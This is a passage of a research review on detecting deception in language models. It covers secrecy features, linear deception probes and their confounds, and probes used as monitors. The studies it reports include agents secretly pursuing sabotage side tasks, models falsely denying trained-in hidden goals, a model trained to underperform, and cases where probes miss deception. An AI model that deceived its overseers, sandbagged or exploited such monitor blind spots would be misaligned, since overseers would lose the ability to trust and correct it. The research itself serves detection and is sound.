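Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, trace features in attribution graphs instead of selecting heads. The system prompt gives Qwen3-4B a random string, such as "xhf2l1jk", with an instruction to keep it hidden. A user then asks for the string, and Lim and colleagues classify any reply that doesn't reveal it as deceptive. This definition is broad because a model that openly says it can't share the string would count as deceptive, even though it has told the user nothing false.

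They started from words such as "private" and "hidden", followed the edges of the graphs towards the output, and noted features linked to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept the 112 features that reversed the model's behaviour on a prompt when changed, then studied the ten that occurred most often. Two of these, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each fed into six of the ten features in the circuit, compared with an average of 1.6.

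Lim and colleagues don't say whether their graphs hold attention fixed, but they probably do. They built the graphs with circuit-tracer, a software library that follows the approach of Ameisen and colleagues, which calculates edges with attention frozen. Such graphs would leave out one of the most obvious ways to keep the string secret. To reveal the string, some head presumably has to copy it from the system prompt. A secrecy feature could prevent this by turning the head's attention away from the string, and a graph with frozen attention would have no edge for that effect. The graph could show the feature promoting a refusal, which would produce the same reply through a different mechanism.

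The steering experiments are evidence about the features themselves. Steering the ten features negatively together made the model reveal the string on every prompt where it had hidden it. Steering only the two central features negatively also did this on every such prompt, while pairs drawn from the other eight did so on an average of 45.8%. Positive steering gave less clear evidence. Strengthening the ten features made the model hide the string on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the string on half of those where it had hidden it.

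The strength of the edits is one reason for caution. Negative steering subtracted five times a feature's activation, so an activation of 2 became −8. This goes well beyond switching the feature off, and an ordinary run would not produce a negative activation. Lim and colleagues mention that they tested only one strength.

These results are evidence that the two features strongly influence whether Qwen3-4B reveals a secret it has been told to keep. They don't confirm the circuit in the graph, because changing a feature tests all of its effects at once, possibly including effects on attention that the graph omits. Repeating the steering with every attention pattern frozen at its unsteered values would show whether the features need to redirect attention to have their effect. If the model stopped revealing the string, the explanation would have to include the QK part missing from the graph.

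### Experiments for the open questions

| Study | What the main intervention changed | What remains open | Experiment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Whole outputs of 46 heads | Whether an instruction to lie changes where these heads read or what they read there | Pattern-only and value-only patches between prompts that differ only in "lying" and "truthful" |
| Huan and colleagues | MLP outputs, attention routes and whole head outputs | Whether the template tokens serve lying in particular | The same blocked routes on requests for an unusual but honest answer |
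| Pandey | Whole outputs of the shared heads | Whether their values carry the signal of an error | A value-only patch between matched prompts with right and wrong users |
| Genadi and colleagues | A vector added to head outputs | Whether attention to the user's doubt causes reversals | Reduced attention to the doubt, with values unchanged |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Whole outputs of selected heads during one sentence | Whether the attention shifts that predict commitment help to cause it | A transplant of only the selected heads' weights on the earlier text, scored by the rate of deception |
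| Lim and colleagues | Feature activations | Whether the features work by redirecting attention | The same steering with all attention patterns frozen |

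## Deception probes: detecting a signal and explaining behaviour

Head-level studies of lying look for the components that a lie depends on. Deception probes are meant only to detect when a model deceives someone. Researchers train these classifiers on activations from deceptive and honest responses. A simple probe takes almost no extra compute to run, since the model has already computed the activations, and it may detect a lie that can't be identified from the text alone. But it may not help explain the lie.

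### What a probe reads

Most deception probes are linear. At each token of a response, the probe takes the dot product of the residual stream vector $x_i$ with a learned vector $w$, and the response's score is usually the average over tokens. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is too. Leaving out constants and normalisation,

$$w\cdot x_i = w\cdot x_i^{(0)} + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w\cdot c^h_j) + \sum_\ell w\cdot m^\ell_i$$

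where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, $h$ runs over the heads in the layers before the probe, and $m^\ell_i$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$.

The probe returns only the total, so its score, like any measure of head output, doesn't show which position the information came from or whether a change in the score came from routing or content. A researcher would have to calculate the separate terms to find out.

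A probe detects information that later heads could take from a position as content, but its score also doesn't show whether any later component uses that information. Suppose the residual vector has only two entries, the probe reads the first, and every later head and MLP reads only the second. The probe could be right every time, yet erasing the first entry would leave the model's answer unchanged.

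### The instruction-pair probe

The probe that most later work builds on comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train it:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's response after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person, and again after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
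3. Record the residual stream at each token of the response except the last five. This usually stops before the words that make the statement true or false.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict which of the two prompts came before the response.

The response is the same in both cases, so the probe can use only what the prompt changed inside the model. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested the probe on much more complex situations, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, although the training examples contained nothing like these schemes. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

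The training labels record which prompt the model received. A prompt to pretend to be deceptive may simultaneously lead the model to play a character, represent its upcoming statement as false, and depart from its usual standards of honesty. The probe can use any of these differences, and its success on the training pairs doesn't show which ones it uses.

### Presence, meaning and use

A probe's accuracy bears on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the activations contain a signal that separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones, whether that signal is about deception, and whether the model uses it to produce its output.

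High probe accuracy on new examples of the same kind is enough to show that a signal is present. Researchers also need examples in which deception occurs without its usual accompaniments, or the accompaniments occur without deception, to find out whether the signal is about deception. They need an intervention to show that the model uses the signal. Only this question of use requires an account of routing and content, because a signal can affect the output only if later components read it and pass on its effects.

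Most published failures concern what the signal means. Natarajan and colleagues tested the instruction-pair probe in Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. On one, where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. But when they trained a new probe for each dataset on part of the data and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the model's activations contained a signal that separated lies from honest answers in almost every dataset, but the original probe had learned a different signal.

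Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer for 2.7%. The best single probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797. They conclude that deception takes several forms and that organisations should match probes to the form they are most worried about.

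### Role-play and obedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked whether earlier probes track truth or something that usually accompanies it. They gave models personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and collected false answers to questions that the same models answered correctly as ordinary assistants.

At first the false answers came with persona prompts and the true ones with an assistant prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In a separate test of compliance, they asked for simple sums with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, and the wrong answer followed it, as in "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

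| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues also trained the role-play probe, using characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on the ordinary persona test. These probes seem to have learned partly to detect disobedience. In ordinary conversation, disobedience and falsehood often occur together because models learn to be honest.

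The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt required a wrong answer, so the obedient answer was false. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, but its high score under a shared persona is good evidence that separating obedience from truth helped. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar tests but only 0.171 under a shared persona.

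*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour, tested the instruction-pair and role-play probes on false statements that deceive nobody. Both probes flagged 87–100% of responses as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited an actor's line. They did much better when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, wrongly flagging less than 36% of responses. When the model played a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of responses and the instruction-pair probe 4%.

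The two studies judge probes by opposite criteria. Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's falsehood as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and may still leave a user misinformed, so a probe passes their test when it flags a medieval physician's false claims. Gupta and colleagues count such a falsehood as honest because the model isn't trying to fool anyone, so a probe passes theirs when it ignores a medieval peasant's false claims. Circuit analysis would not settle which is right, because the disagreement is about what the probe should detect.

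### Denials and inverted probes

Some lies use exactly the same words as an honest answer. In one part of the benchmark Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question after showing elsewhere that they know it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this part for Llama-3.3-70B. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether a reply denied knowledge would have scored 0.916.

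To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Directions based on deceptive and honest role-play mostly failed, because they had been tracking the wording of the denial. They also built a direction from questions that a model could certainly answer and questions that nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. It detects whether the model knows the answer, which determines whether the denial is a lie in these cases, but it would not help detect other kinds of lies.

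A score far below chance can look like evidence that a deceptive model has hidden or erased the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that it need not be. In his game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and reverse it for a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the required answer always agree there, so the labels can't determine which one the probe measures. With rivals they are always opposites, so for the same probe

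$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived every rival. A probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, so it detected the required answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. In two models that deceived rivals because of an instruction, the ally-trained probes scored 0.015 and 0.019, and the probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

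The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may just read a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. But the result still shows that a probe's answers can be inverted even when the model still represents the truth. This could also explain the probes that gave mostly wrong answers in the later layers of a lying Llama 2.

Passing a check on honest conversations doesn't remove the ambiguity. Jayabahu compared two probes on one version of the instructions in Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on that version and the other on a different version. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but their AUROCs for the truth in conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. He studied what probes measure and did not test whether the model uses that information.

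### Lies that nobody asked for

Researchers usually create deceptive examples by telling a model to deceive, but a monitor is most useful for catching lies that nobody requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compared instructed and unprompted deception in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It measured how often a probe scored a deceptive response higher than a truthful response to the same prompt. The probe did so almost every time for instructed deception, but it did no better than chance or only slightly better for unprompted deception, in both models and with both kinds of training data tested.

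The unprompted sample was small and its lies were subtle, so doubtful labels may explain some of the misses. In one example, an AI that manages shipments answers a religious leader's question about the safety of donations. The response labelled truthful and the one labelled deceptive both disclose that explosives passed through the AI's checks, and the probe gave each a 9% probability of being a lie. The response labelled deceptive is more reassuring, but it doesn't obviously contain a lie.

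The information needed to detect unprompted deception may still be present. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes trained on the model's responses reached an AUROC of 0.981 on new ones, while the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918. This suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from training probes on one kind of deception and testing them on another.

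### The case for monitors that don't explain

The strongest evidence for probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. The probes were trained to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, so the researchers didn't have to establish an intention to deceive. Some of the probes read several layers and many tokens at once. One is a small transformer, whose attention over the activations needn't resemble the attention of the model it monitors.

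They tested the probes on AI agents given an ordinary task and a secret instruction to pursue a harmful side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The probes' best AUROCs were 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976.

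The gap was wider when both methods could flag at most 1% of harmless steps. At that limit, the best probe on the largest Qwen model had a detection rate 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a text monitor's on steps after sabotage began. The comparison is incomplete because several commercial models refused too many monitoring requests to be compared fairly.

The agents had instructions to sabotage, so these results don't show that probes detect unprompted misbehaviour. Tests on Chinese models come closer, because these models sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions without any instruction in the prompt to do so. All four types of probe separated the false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest.

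In another test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so only its denial was false. A probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the researchers had removed the models' written reasoning.

On eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. One model's goal was active only for business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to them but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. A company that used the probe to audit only the free version would probably miss the goal.

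The probes achieve all this without showing which heads wrote the signal or whether the model uses it. That is acceptable for a monitor, because its operator cares about how many lies it catches and how many honest responses it flags. If disobedience reliably accompanies sabotage in a company's software agents, a detector of disobedience is enough to monitor for sabotage. Gupta and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of this research, accept that a signal can be useful for detection even if changing it doesn't change the behaviour.

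Probes can also help in training without explaining a model's behaviour. Hollinsworth and Dombrowski's study of unprompted lies is mainly about using a probe to select responses for careful checking before they become training data. With a threshold that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% in a 405-billion-parameter one. But when they trained the probe on a different dataset, it could flag too many honest responses to be practical, roughly half of them in one case.

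If lies are rare, a detector that flags few honest answers can still produce mostly false alarms. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught more than 47% of lies in any model. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, fewer than 5% of the answers such a detector flagged would be lies.

The argument for using a monitor without explaining it holds only while the signal continues to accompany deception. An operator who knew that a probe tracked disobedience could have predicted that it would fail the square-bracket test. But better test examples can show what the signal means without anyone tracing a circuit. Tracing how the signal travels matters when someone wants to repair the model, or suspects that it could produce the same lie by a route the probe doesn't cover.

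### From detecting to controlling

Luikham found that the best place to detect deception was different from the best place to change it, although the two might be the same if a probe's signal drove the output. In the scenarios with an incentive but no instruction, a probe on the response reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, while a probe at the last token of the prompt reached 53%, close to chance. Yet the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. Subtracting a deception direction found there turned 86% of fabricated answers into honest ones when the direction came from unprompted deception, and 97% when it came from instructed deception. Random directions did so 35% of the time.

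The result comes from one model and a small number of fabrications, and another language model judged the answers. The steering also acted on every token and, like other changes to the residual stream, could work by altering attention, content or both. Still, the result is a clear reason not to choose where to intervene by finding the most accurate probe.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) drew a conclusion about routing from probes alone. They told two models to judge statements truthfully, neutrally or deceptively. Under all three instructions, probes in the middle layers could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The researchers infer that the factual information survives and that later layers change which answer the model selects. They acknowledge that their probes "cannot causally prove this routing".

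The evidence that the facts survive is also weaker than it seems, for the reason Jayabahu gives. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction. When a model follows an instruction to answer incorrectly, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer could be detecting the fact, the planned reply or both. Training one probe on all three conditions, with truth as the label, would better test whether the fact is present. Testing the claim about later layers would require intervening on the components that supposedly switch the answer.

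### Detection and policy routing

Two papers by Frank address what happens between a model detecting a concept and responding to it. Frank calls this "routing", meaning policy routing, which is much broader than the attention routing of a single head. It could involve attention patterns, head content and MLPs, and in principle it could change while every attention pattern stayed the same. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes it as an abstraction inferred from the effects of interventions, not a module at some location in the model.

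His test case is political censorship, because models respond very differently to the same questions. He wrote 24 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government and 24 matched prompts on other topics. Probes separated the two groups with 100% accuracy in all nine models, at every layer he examined. But in Qwen3-8B, probes that separated food from technology also reached 100%, and so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels at nearly every layer. With 48 examples and 4,096 numbers per example, a linear classifier can fit any labelling, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence that a probe has found a meaningful distinction.

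Frank then trained probes on five of the six political topics and tested them on the remaining one. Probes trained on shuffled labels should score about 50% on prompts outside the training set. Those trained on the correct labels scored 93.8–99.0% in four models, but a human review of 128 answers in Chinese, which allowed more than one label per answer, found that the models responded in very different ways.

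| Model | Accuracy on new topics | Common kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Propaganda 94%, accurate 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | Propaganda 78%, evasive 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Accurate 88%, refusal 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Evasive 59%, accurate 34% |

These are the best layers, which Frank chose after seeing the results. Averaged over a range of middle and late layers fixed in advance, accuracy was 78.8% for GLM-4 and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. Some topics had only two test prompts. Even so, a signal that is easy to detect in all four models can't by itself explain why one produces propaganda and another gives accurate answers. A direction taken from one model had no useful effect in another, though, so the models may represent political sensitivity differently.

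Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looks for the components that turn detection into refusal. He proposes that a "gate" head in the middle layers starts the process and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal. In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate ranked only 149th of 1,152 heads by direct logit attribution on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on a larger set of 120. It contributed less than 1% of the total.

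Frank identified the gate by swapping head activations between sensitive prompts and matched controls. He measured how much each swap changed the model's preference for the continuation it would give to the control. Of ten candidate heads, the gate had the strongest combined effect across both directions of the swap. Removing it also reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads he tested. Removing the corresponding head reduced the contributions of three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

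The effects in Qwen are small. Replacing the gate's activation on a sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and inserting it on a control prompt produced 0.34%. These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 randomised comparisons gave an equally strong result. But the gate's effect was about 1% when activations were exchanged, which is close to its contribution of below 1% under direct attribution. The evidence that attribution missed something important is therefore the later heads' dependence on the gate, not the size of the gate's effect. Exchanging activations in all 1,152 heads would show whether any that Frank did not test matter more.

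A single head has an even weaker effect on generated text. People judged that Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests normally and 32 with the gate disabled. Intervening on a larger group of heads across several layers reduced refusals substantially, but in Gemma-2-2B even a group intervention changed almost nothing. Frank therefore describes the gate as a trigger within a distributed process, not a switch that determines the response. MLPs also supplied about 23% of the direct attribution in Qwen, but he did not break down their contribution.

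The experiments do not show how far this policy routing depends on attention routing. Qwen's gate attends mainly to the politically relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on matched controls. That looks like a change in routing, but the word itself also differs between the prompts. Exchanging or removing the head's whole activation cannot separate the two, because it affects attention and content together. Patching the attention pattern and the values separately between matched prompts would show which matters at the gate. Separate tests of the amplifiers' queries, keys and values would show whether the gate changes where they attend or what they read. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting tokens, which would fit a signal that passes through content, but Frank did not test this.
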